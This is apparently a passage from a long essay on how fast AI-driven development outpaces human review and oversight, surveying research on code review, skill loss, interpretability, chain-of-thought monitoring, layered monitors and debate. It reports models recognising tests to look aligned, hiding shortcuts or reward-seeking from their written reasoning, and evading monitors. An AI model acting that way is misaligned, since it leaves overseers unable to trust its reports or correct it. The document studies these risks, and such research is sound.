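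The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The changes also got larger, and longer working hours explained at most a fifth of the increase. Because developers chose when to start using AI, the size of its effect is less certain. The researchers' main estimate, based on comparing developers with colleagues in the same months, is that AI raised a developer's output by about 1.5 times.

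The number of pull requests across the company grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that got an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Human reviews also became less likely to include a comment. The share of all pull requests on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39 to 21 percent, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at around half.

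The share of pull requests with written comments fell from 39 to 21 percent while the total grew by a factor of 3.1, so the number with written comments grew by a factor of about 1.7, barely faster than the number of reviewers. If reviewers could not have commented on more, keeping the share at 39 percent would have limited the total to roughly the same growth. The company avoided that limit, as He and colleagues put it, "by routing work around human review rather than by reviewing faster".

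Code quality didn't visibly collapse. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures would miss hidden defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain, some of which might take years to matter. The company was also unusually favourable to AI and set no limit on how much developers could spend on it. The results show that one company could accept much less human review for about ten months without obvious damage, but not that the review had been unnecessary.

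In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a larger gap between activity and finished work. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Using every generation of tools raised commits, which are saved sets of code changes, by 180 percent, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50 percent, and releases of finished software by only 30 percent.

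The 180 percent includes commits made by autonomous agents, but the 30 percent excludes any effect those agents had on releases, because the researchers couldn't isolate it. Without the agents, commits rose by about 140 percent, a fairer comparison that is still nearly five times the increase in releases.

To explain the gap, Demirer and colleagues model software as a chain of stages, from lines of code to releases. Each stage combines the previous stage's output with new effort, which is mostly human in the later stages. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between these two inputs, so extra code is a very poor replacement for the human work that follows. With their fitted values, unlimited code would raise output at the next stage by only 59 percent if human effort there stayed the same. Carried through the remaining stages, that increase would raise releases by about 9 percent.

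The researchers fitted those values to autocomplete, the oldest of the tools, which suggests code as a person types. Newer agents did better than the model predicted because they also help with later stages, such as preparing pull requests. So the bottleneck moves as AI takes over more of the chain. The 0.25 figure is only a rough guide, since the researchers call their model highly stylised and assume the same elasticity at every stage.

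It isn't clear how much of the gap is due to review. Developers also have to decide what to build, test it and judge whether it is ready, and a release may come long after the code is written. There may also be little demand for more software. The number of new apps on Apple's store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but the total number of user ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months didn't rise.

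### When people stop insisting on review

In the model used by Demirer and colleagues, AI output is worthless until a person has reviewed it, except where AI needs no review. That assumption makes human effort essential at a partly automated stage. But code can run without anyone having read it, and by the end of the study period, the company that He and colleagues studied was putting almost a third of its changes through without human review. Those changes still counted towards its target.

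*Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026), a review of the software evidence, recommends matching the amount of human review to the risk, because requiring a person to read every line would limit AI agents to the speed of human review. A change to documentation might need very little review, while a dangerous change might need several independent tests and approval from the person responsible for that part of the code. This is sensible for ordinary software, but it means that somebody decides how much human review slows the work.

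The same holds for the month of study in AI research. Part of that month may be unavoidable for now, because people still notice failed approaches and dishonest results that AI agents miss or leave out. People spend the rest of it because they want to understand a system before they build on it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that developers of open-source AI projects already tend to review less as they automate more. Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest that a growing volume of changes pushes developers to use AI for review.

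The cap of six therefore holds only while people insist on the month of study, and they gain more speed by dropping it as AI gets faster. At the original pace, skipping the study shortens a round from six months to five, a 1.2-fold speedup. Once AI does its part ten times faster, skipping the study cuts the round from 1.5 months to half a month, a threefold speedup. When AI is 100 times faster, the round falls from 1.05 months to about a day and a half, a 21-fold speedup.

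## What happens when people stop following the work

A company can lose the month of study without ever deciding to drop it. People may keep approving every step while understanding less and less of what they approve. Their approvals then stop slowing the work down, and the unplanned limit on its speed disappears.

### More work than people can read

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which describes the company as of about May 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark predict that engineers will stop writing code and only review Claude's once Claude writes code as well as they do. If engineers can't keep up with Claude, "human review will become the bottleneck to AI development". Favaro and Clark report that this has already started, with human code review becoming a new bottleneck as staff pushed more code through the company.

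Anthropic has since added an automated Claude reviewer that checks every proposed code change for bugs and security flaws. When the company tested it on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that engineers had missed and that later caused incidents on claude.ai.

Some OpenAI researchers say they have mostly stopped reading code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* quotes Daniel Selsam, who has worked at OpenAI for almost five years: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Selsam adds that researchers are losing both the ability and the will to take real ownership of work that models drive. The paper also quotes a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher, roon, who wrote that staff have "really no choice but to ask another astra" to read what the first one produced. According to roon, people were still reading the code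 one or one and a half model generations earlier. Two people's remarks can't establish what a whole company does, but both describe a recent change.

Open-source projects leave public records of their reviews. *Comprehension Audits*, by Ronald Bodkin, Bahrad Sokhansanj and Gillian Hadfield, examines these records for 224 organisations on GitHub, covering every public project of 179 AI developers and the AI projects of 45 larger organisations. It compares the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. By the end, about 17 percent of pull requests carried some trace of AI, such as a footer added by a coding tool. The true share of pull requests made with AI is higher, because many tools leave no trace.

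They also separated 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. They call these "fleet" accounts and describe them as using automation, though they chose the accounts by volume alone and didn't check whether AI wrote the code.

| Pull requests | Human review, early 2024 | Human review, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
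|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trace of AI | 77–78% | 79% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Some trace of AI | none detected | 71% | none detected | 1.4 |
| Fleet accounts | 44–55% | 20% | 1.4–2.2 | 0.8 |

Outside the fleet accounts, people were about as likely as before to review a change, but they wrote less than half as many comments per line. The decline was just as clear for code that showed no trace of AI, though AI had probably written some of that code too.

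In the published monthly figures, the decline came from growth in the amount of code under review. People left about 1.9 times as many comments in June 2026 as in March 2024, but the changes they reviewed contained about 4.4 times as many lines. Comments per reviewed pull request fell only from about 1.4 to 1.1, so reviewers were doing more than before, on much longer changes. Some of that length may come from program-generated files, which the study counted as code. A reviewer can also understand a change without commenting on it.

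The fleet accounts look worse, and their share of merged pull requests tripled to 15 percent. But their review rate fell partly because new projects entered the sample. In the 332 projects active throughout, people still reviewed 44 percent of the fleet accounts' changes in June 2026, close to the rate in early 2024, though the comments got much sparser there too.

### Skills that need practice

Reviewers need the skill to judge a change as well as the time to read it. In *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper on industrial control, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation makes that kind of skill hard to keep. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves the operator to watch the system and step in when it fails. Stepping in takes more skill than the routine work did, but the operator no longer gets the practice that maintained that skill.

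Favaro and Clark quote an Anthropic employee writing about days when everything breaks: "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether AI help stops people from learning in the first place. The study recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. More than half had at least seven years of coding experience. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, such as writing a timer that prints every second while other functions run. Half of the programmers, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could see their code and write the whole answer on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

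The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67 percent, according to Anthropic, which supported the research. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The effect size was 0.74 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, a typical person in the group without AI would have outscored about 77 percent of the AI group. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could easily be chance, although four people in the other group ran out of time on the second task.

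The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill a reviewer of AI work needs most. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own.

How people used the assistant also mattered. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI group into six patterns:

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
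|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had AI write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had AI find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had AI write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

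These groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions. Still, those who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the people without AI, and on this small task they took only two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything.

Shen and Tamkin had trouble getting people to work without AI. In the first pilot, 35 percent of those who were supposed to avoid it used it anyway. In the second, after an explicit warning, about 25 percent still did. For the main study, the researchers moved to a platform where they could record screens.

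The experiment's quiz came straight after the task, so it didn't measure what people would have known a month later. The assistant was GPT-4o in a chat window, far weaker than the agents of late 2026. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, because people don't have to think about what to ask.

Most other evidence points the same way. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), controlled experiments have repeatedly found that AI help can raise immediate performance while later unaided ability stays flat or falls, though the effect depends a good deal on how people interact with the AI. The paper does not conclude that AI is eroding learning at scale. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri (2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers, and 37 percent described taking on work that had been beyond their reach. Many said they had learned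 new skills with AI, though people are poor judges of how much they have learned.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) may explain why both can be true. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice site that doesn't enforce limits on AI, and checked which of them reached in-person contests that ban it. The results are consistent with the contests admitting people who use AI alongside practice and excluding people who use it instead of practice. Both kinds of user can produce the same output on the practice site. A manager looking at finished work would have the same trouble telling such workers apart.

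In recursive self-improvement every system is new, so even a researcher with twenty years' experience has to learn how the latest one works. Researchers usually learn this by building the system, and they lose that chance when they delegate the work. Shen and Tamkin studied people in a similar position, who were experienced but facing something new. The problem would affect an AI company's senior researchers even though they learned their trade before AI could do it for them, and even if a takeoff were over before their skills faded.

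### Trust after early successes

At Anthropic, staff correct Claude, redirect it or take over from it less often than they did a year earlier, even on hard tasks. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude's success rate reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude scores each session, counting it as a success if Claude clearly did the task without needing correction. Most of the rise is probably real improvement. But engineers also make fewer corrections when they stop looking closely, and the figures don't show how much of the rise comes from that.

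It is reasonable to check a system less as it becomes more reliable, but if its output grows as fast as its error rate falls, the number of errors stays the same. Suppose an AI produces 100 results a week and 10 percent contain a serious error. A reviewer finds an error in every ten results on average, so reading them feels worthwhile. Later the AI produces 10,000 results a week, and 0.1 percent contain a serious error. There are still ten serious errors a week, but the reviewer now has to read about 1,000 results to find one. Most people would decide that reading was a waste of time long before they found it.

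Early successes can also come from unrepresentative cases. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had led a session off course and asked Claude models what they would have done next. The best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. In the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time. Someone who mainly remembered Claude improving on bad decisions would trust it too much when the researcher's own choice was good.

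Selsam raises a more serious problem in *Personal Statement on AI Risk*. Models are getting so good at recognising their situation that researchers are losing the ability to test how they act when they believe nobody is watching. "Models will increasingly seem aligned even when they are not," Selsam writes. If that is right, a long run of good behaviour is weaker evidence of alignment than it looks, and a longer run would add little.

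Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, has described the progression as a series of steps. In July 2026 he put Anthropic on the third, where people step in only for exceptions, and said it was pushing towards the fourth, where Claude starts most of the agents. People at that stage "steer by intent and monitor by exception". This works if the exceptions get flagged, but an error that no automatic check recognises wouldn't reach a person.

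### Competitors who skip the check

Suppose two equal companies use AI that does its part of each round ten times faster than people did. One still gives people a month to study the work, so each round takes 1.5 months. The other skips the study and finishes a round in half a month. If each round doubles capability, then after six months the first company has improved 16-fold and the second 4,096-fold. Before AI sped up the work, skipping the study would have put the second company only one doubling ahead after two and a half years.

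Skipping can also slow a company down. Bodkin and colleagues note that a flaw in a trained model is expensive to remove, because the company has to train the model again. But even if the second company had to throw away every third round, it would still improve 256-fold in those six months. Bodkin and colleagues add that some flaws may be impossible to detect after training, and an undetected flaw doesn't slow the company down, at least until it causes harm. Competition therefore gives companies a reason to avoid mistakes that show up quickly, but little reason to avoid the rest.

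Favaro and Clark see the same difficulty with slowing down in general. They think more time would probably be good for the world, but a pause by one company would mainly change which company is ahead. They expect Anthropic would slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did so.

The pressure also exists inside a company. At the software firm that He and colleagues studied, a change counted towards the output target whether or not anyone had reviewed it, so developers gained nothing by waiting for a careful reader.

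Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to give outside evaluators deep access, which Bodkin and colleagues take as a sign that companies also compete to look safe. But neither company has agreed to the test *Comprehension Audits* proposes, in which the evaluators would check whether the company's staff understand the work.

### Haven't managers always done this?

The head of a hospital doesn't follow every operation, and nobody thinks the hospital is out of control. Large organisations depend on people approving work they couldn't do or explain in detail, so it isn't obvious why approving an AI's work should be different.

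Programmers once wrote in assembly language, which spells out individual instructions for the processor. Now they write in higher-level languages, and a program called a compiler translates their code into instructions that hardly anyone reads. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) uses this change as an analogy for how AI could improve oversight. Once developers stopped following the details, they could write more complex software that still did roughly what they intended.

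The comparison with compilers holds best for narrow work with a clear specification. A compiler does one job by fixed rules, and years of use have exposed most of its faults. A research agent chooses its own way to reach a goal, and its successor may replace it within months, before anyone has learned how it tends to fail.

The comparison with managers holds as long as somebody further down understands the work. The head of a hospital can ask the surgeon, and an AI company's chief executive doesn't need to understand a training method if the engineer responsible can explain it. In the situation roon describes, only another copy of Astra has read the code, so the engineer would have to ask the model before answering the executive.

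Employees also differ, so one may notice a problem that another missed or report one that another hid. Copies of one model are likely to share its blind spots, so when a company has Claude review code that Claude wrote, the review is less independent than one by another engineer would be.

In other respects AI is easier to supervise than people are. As Chan and colleagues note, AI systems leave extensive logs and written reasoning, and a company can monitor them constantly in ways that employees wouldn't accept. With these records, a manager could know far more about the work than any manager has before, but someone has to read them, or the company has to trust another AI to do it.

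### Measuring whether oversight keeps pace

Chan and colleagues define oversight as understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it. They focus most on the oversight gap, the difference between the oversight the research needs and what it gets. They treat capacity for oversight separately, because a company may have plenty of capable reviewers and not use them.

Automation could move the gap in either direction. It might free researchers from routine work and give them better monitoring tools. Or they might spend the free time on making AI more capable, while the agents produce more work to check and each decision matters more. To find out which is happening, the paper proposes fourteen metrics, and six of them bear directly on whether people still follow the work:

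| Metric | What a company would record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team tests | How often its safeguards catch an AI that it has told to sabotage research | Can't show whether an AI would try this unprompted |
| High-stakes decisions | How far AI shaped decisions such as starting a large training run, and who checked it | Staff may understate AI's role |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent reviewing AI output, from tracking software | Hours don't show how carefully people read |
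| Defect reviews | The share of AI outputs with defects, by how much review each had | Nobody counts the defects that nobody finds |
| Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI to sabotage work or hide misbehaviour | An AI may avoid detection |
| Permission lists | What AI may do without human approval | Practice may differ from the written rule |

The permission lists and time records are among the easiest to start with. The defect reviews take the most effort, but they are the only one of the six that tracks the gap directly. If 2 percent of the changes that people reviewed later turned out to have a serious defect, compared with 6 percent of unreviewed changes, human review would seem to be catching defects. If both figures were 2 percent, the reviewers might be approving changes without understanding them. They might also be reviewing the riskiest changes well while the easy ones go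 through unread. A company would have to review a random sample of changes to tell which.

Bodkin and colleagues object that metrics like these have no set level at which a company should stop. The metrics also don't measure understanding itself. An engineer could spend six hours a day on review at a company with few known defects and still be unable to explain what the latest system does.

Many of the measures also come late, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. If a company takes three months to discover a defect and a generation lasts two weeks, the defective system will already have helped build about six generations of successors.

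## Tools that help people understand faster

Better tools might let a company shorten its month of study instead of skipping it. Suppose they cut the study to a week, or about 0.25 months. When AI does its part ten times faster, a round then takes 0.75 months instead of 1.5. A competitor that skips the study takes 0.5 months, so it is 1.5 times as fast instead of three times, and skipping becomes much less tempting. But when AI does its part 100 times faster, a round takes 0.3 months with the week of study and 0.05 months without it, a sixfold difference. To keep that difference small, the tools would have to improve about as fast as the AI.

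Saving time this way helps only if people still understand the system at the end. A reviewer who finishes early because another model judged the system safe may be no better able to explain the system than before.

### Looking inside a model

As a language model processes text, it represents what it has worked out so far in long lists of numbers, which researchers call activations. Amodei (2025), in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, explains why nobody can read them one neuron at a time. Models store more concepts than they have neurons, so most neurons respond to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas. Researchers have built several tools that turn activations into something more useful:

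| Method | What goes in | What a person gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations from a large body of text | A dictionary of concepts, and which ones are active at each point | Misses many concepts and rebuilds the activations imperfectly |
| Circuit tracing | One prompt and the concepts active while the model answers it | A diagram of which concepts led to which | A model probably contains millions of circuits |
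| Steering vector | Activations from two contrasting prompts | A way to strengthen or weaken a tendency | Changes behaviour without explaining it |
| Jacobian lens | Activations and their average effect on later output | The concepts the model is ready to put into words | Leaves out most routine processing |
| Natural language autoencoder | One activation | A few paragraphs describing it | Invents details |

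Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to find more than 30 million concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model from 2024. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more, so those 30 million were probably a few percent of the total. Circuit tracing shows how such concepts interact. When Claude names the capital of the state containing Dallas, "Dallas" activates "Texas", and "Texas" together with "capital" activates "Austin".

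The Jacobian lens, introduced in July 2026, measures how each activation affects a model's eventual output, averaged over many contexts (*Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026). Anthropic found that Claude reasons flexibly with the concepts the lens picks out. For example, once "France" is active, Claude can use it to identify the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked these concepts, Claude still held normal conversations but lost its more advanced reasoning.

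The natural language autoencoder gives the most readable output. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy describes an activation in words. The other sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation from it. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding it accurately, so the description has to carry the information. The researchers measure success as:

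share explained = 1 − (rebuilding error / error from always guessing the average activation)

The autoencoders recovered 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations. The reward didn't require readable text, so the two copies could in principle have developed a private code. But when the researchers paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French, the rebuilt activations were only slightly less accurate. Most of the information therefore seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

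One of their findings concerned early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions kept mentioning Russian long before the answer began, as if the model were treating the user as a likely native Russian speaker. They saw the same pattern with Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. They guessed that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in its original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

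This is a good example of a tool improving human understanding. The researchers could point to the faulty data and explain the behaviour without the autoencoder, and anyone who doubted the explanation could look at the same data.

Other findings are harder to confirm. In one test, researchers asked Claude for a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. Claude answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had relied on an answer it worked out in advance, and circuit tracing supported this. References to deception also appeared in them, but only at the moment when Claude gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model had noticed the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive. That reading is plausible, but it depends on how they interpreted a few words of machine-written text.

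The descriptions also contain many false statements, and further training didn't make these rarer. For a passage about a royal dynasty, for instance, a description may name a king the passage never mentions. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur at several neighbouring points in the text are more reliable than those that don't. But the researchers could test this only for claims about the text, because they can't look up what the model was thinking. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, objects that the tool "can hallucinate the cognition you're trying to monitor".

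One experiment partly answers this objection. The researchers asked Claude for an odd number, but told it in the background instructions that even numbers earned a reward. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then took a description of its activations, changed "reward" to "penalty", converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often. In this case, at least, the description captured something that affected what the model did.

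### A race with capability

In April 2025, Amodei described interpretability as being in a race with model intelligence. He said he would bet strongly that within five to ten years it could reliably diagnose problems even in very advanced AI, much as an MRI scan does for a patient. But he also thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. If it did, and interpretability took at least five years, interpretability would arrive at least three years too late. Amodei hoped more researchers would join the field. He also hoped export controls on chips would give democracies a lead of a year or two, some of which they could use to work on interpretability, but that lead alone wouldn't make up the three years.

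Since then, two of the leading teams have lowered their aims. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain why their team at Google DeepMind stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, whose reconstruction errors showed no sign of going away. It had also expected classifiers based on these tools to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. According to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, Neel Nanda, one of the founders of the field, no longer sees a path to deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking.

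The team now works on practical problems where it can measure success. Its main example comes from Anthropic, whose alignment tests found no misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers made a steering vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they used it to weaken the model's awareness of being tested, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 percent. Years of work on sparse autoencoders hadn't produced anything better for this purpose.

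Nanda and colleagues stress that the researchers succeeded with a very incomplete understanding of the model. The company learned that its test results were wrong, which it badly needed to know for safety testing, but the steering vector didn't explain how the model recognised a test or why it misbehaved in 8 percent of cases.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on December 3 that Anthropic's team had also shifted from trying to fully understand neural networks to work likely to help safety within about 18 months. The team now concentrates on detecting misaligned reasoning that models don't write down and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

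Some researchers are still more ambitious. Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in a 2026 essay that neural networks may be easier to understand than people thought. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI talked with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

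In 2025, Anthropic stated a goal that interpretability would reliably detect most model problems by 2027. The successes so far are narrower, and mostly involve explaining particular faults that somebody had already noticed or finding faults that other researchers had planted. In one exercise, Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and had four teams investigate it without being told the objective. Amodei reports that several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave the job to AI agents, using the same model. Agents with the natural language autoencoder found the cause more often than agents with other tools, even without access to the training data. This could save people a great deal of time, but they would be relying on an agent's conclusion instead of reading the evidence themselves.

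### Microscope AI

An older proposal, called microscope AI, would use interpretability to learn about the world as well as about models. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger described it in a 2019 essay on the views of Chris Olah, a founder of interpretability research. Developers would train a model to predict something, such as how proteins behave, but never let it act as an agent. Researchers would then study the model's insides to find out what it had learned, and use that knowledge themselves.

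Tools that help people understand faster could let them benefit from a very capable model without having to trust its plans or advice. The process would also depend on human understanding, because knowledge that nobody understood would be useless.

People have learned new concepts from AI models on a small scale. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero that were new to human chess theory, and showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated them. The grandmasters then got better at solving new positions based on the same concepts. Amodei notes that models predict protein and DNA data well without giving people much biological insight, and that interpretability has begun to reveal some of the patterns they use.

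The obvious problem with using microscope AI during a takeoff is speed, because researchers would still work at a human pace while a competitor could ask its model for the answer and act on it. Microscope AI also requires a deep understanding of networks, which Google DeepMind and Anthropic no longer treat as their main goal. Hubinger reported that Olah expected models might get easier to interpret as their concepts became clearer, then harder again as they developed concepts that people don't have. A superintelligence would have such concepts, so microscope AI might fail on the models people most needed to understand.

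### Reading the reasoning

A model's chain of thought is much easier to read than its activations. A model can do only a limited amount of computation for each word it produces, so on a long problem it usually has to write down intermediate steps and build on them. The text therefore contains some of the model's reasoning, and a person or another model can check it for signs of cheating. This is how Epoch AI could tell that Fable 5 had rerun its training to "fish" for a good score.

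Training can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to its behaviour. If developers penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by using it without mentioning it. Training reinforces whichever avoids the penalty, and the second option also keeps the shortcut's benefits.

Google found this effect after unintentionally applying a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, 2026). *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words related to shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4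 percent.

If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to those signs, then for every 100 at the start of training there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the problem got worse.

This was one small training run and not part of any production model. But in a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty was probably the cause. Google cites the incident to help explain why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

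Leaving a model's reasoning alone may not be enough to keep it honest. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes a model trained with a KL penalty, a common training term that keeps a model close to its earlier behaviour. The model learned to cheat while its reasoning described an honest attempt at the task. This may be because honest-looking reasoning was closer to what the earlier model would have written.

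Models may also need less written reasoning over time. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lermen warns that automated researchers looking for efficiency might adopt designs that reason in activations instead of words. If generations lasted only weeks, the company could lose readable reasoning before its staff had a replacement.

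A model's written reasoning already leaves out some of what matters. Lermen cites tests of an earlier Mythos model in which simple detectors trained on its activations found signs that it recognised the test in 29 percent of transcripts, while its text mentioned this in about 1 percent. Some of the detections may have been false alarms, but someone who read only the reasoning would have missed nearly all the cases the detectors flagged.

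People can also take time to discover that a model's reasoning is less trustworthy than they assumed. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, a skill that could help a model hide its intentions. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures it didn't exist yet.

Reading a model's chain of thought can still help people understand what the model did, because it shows them where to look. An engineer who sees a model plan to skip a test can check whether it did, and then explain what happened. A chain of thought that shows no such plan is much weaker evidence that the model behaved well, because it gives the engineer nothing specific to check.

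### Summaries and AI reviewers

At the volumes Lermen expects, people can't read most of the reasoning either, so they would depend heavily on whatever summarised it for them.

Random sampling would avoid this dependence, but it works only for common problems. Suppose AI agents write 10 million passages a day and people read 1,000 of them at random. If 100 passages show an agent hiding a failed experiment, the readers have about a 1 percent chance of seeing any of them. If 10,000 passages do, the chance is about 63 percent. Finding the rare cases requires searching all 10 million passages, which only another model could do.

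Lermen describes a Google DeepMind proposal to search in layers, with cheap monitors checking everything and passing uncertain cases to more capable ones. This reserves expensive reviewers for the uncertain cases, but if a cheap monitor is confidently wrong, no other reviewer sees the case.

People can measure how far to trust an AI reviewer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a model to decide which of their autoencoder's descriptions showed that Claude recognised it was being tested. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the model 97 percent of the time. A similar check would work for many routine reviews.

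It is weaker evidence about a reviewer that might be hiding something, because the reviewer could behave well on any sample it predicted people would check. It is also weak evidence about rare cases. If one description in 1,000 mattered, a sample of 186 would probably contain none of them. Lermen adds that a reliable, aligned AI overseer is one of the goals of alignment research, so a company can't assume it already has one.

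A summary improves understanding most when the reader uses it as a guide to the original work. Moshkovitz used Astra to help her follow a badly written proof, but she had spent years on the problem and could compare Astra's answers with the paper. A manager who reads a one-page summary of a week's experiments usually can't compare it with the original work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no published work on how people could oversee AI output at the volumes automated research would produce.

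### Debate

People could judge a debate between two models rather than trust one model's account. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this form of scalable oversight at OpenAI in 2018. Two copies of an AI defend opposite answers, and each tries to persuade a human judge. The hope is that lying is harder than exposing a lie, since a false argument must have a flaw somewhere and the opponent can point to it.

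Having two AIs debate could save a judge a lot of reading. Suppose they disagree about the result of a calculation with a million steps. The first AI states the value at the halfway point. If the second accepts it, the error must be in the second half, and if not, it must be in the first. They repeat this with the half that contains the error, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check by hand.

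The judge then knows which AI was wrong but still doesn't understand the calculation. Much AI research also can't be divided into such clear steps. If two AIs disagree about whether a training technique will remain safe in a larger system, there may be no single step that settles it. The method also fails if an argument contains a flaw that neither AI can find.

Debate experiments have had encouraging results when the debaters knew something the judge didn't. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had models debate questions about a story that the judges couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without a debate. For weaker AI judges, the figures were 76 and 48 percent.

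A judge can also lack ability rather than information, which is the more relevant problem in a takeoff. Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debates on a wider range of tasks in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024). Debate consistently worked better than having a single AI argue for an answer that might be wrong. Judges also did clearly better with debate than alone when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, but the results were mixed on other tasks.

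In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) estimated how often oversight succeeds when an AI is more capable than its overseer. They looked at an AI rated 400 points higher on Elo, the system used to rank chess players. A player with that advantage should score about 91 percent in a direct contest. Even with a chain of intermediate models, each overseeing a slightly stronger one, oversight succeeded in about 52 percent of cases for debate, 14 percent for the deception game Mafia, 10 percent for finding backdoors hidden in code and 9 percent for a war game. The rates fell further for stronger systems. These are simplified games with models from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures may not carry over, but the trend is a bad sign for oversight during a takeoff.

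### Weak-to-strong supervision

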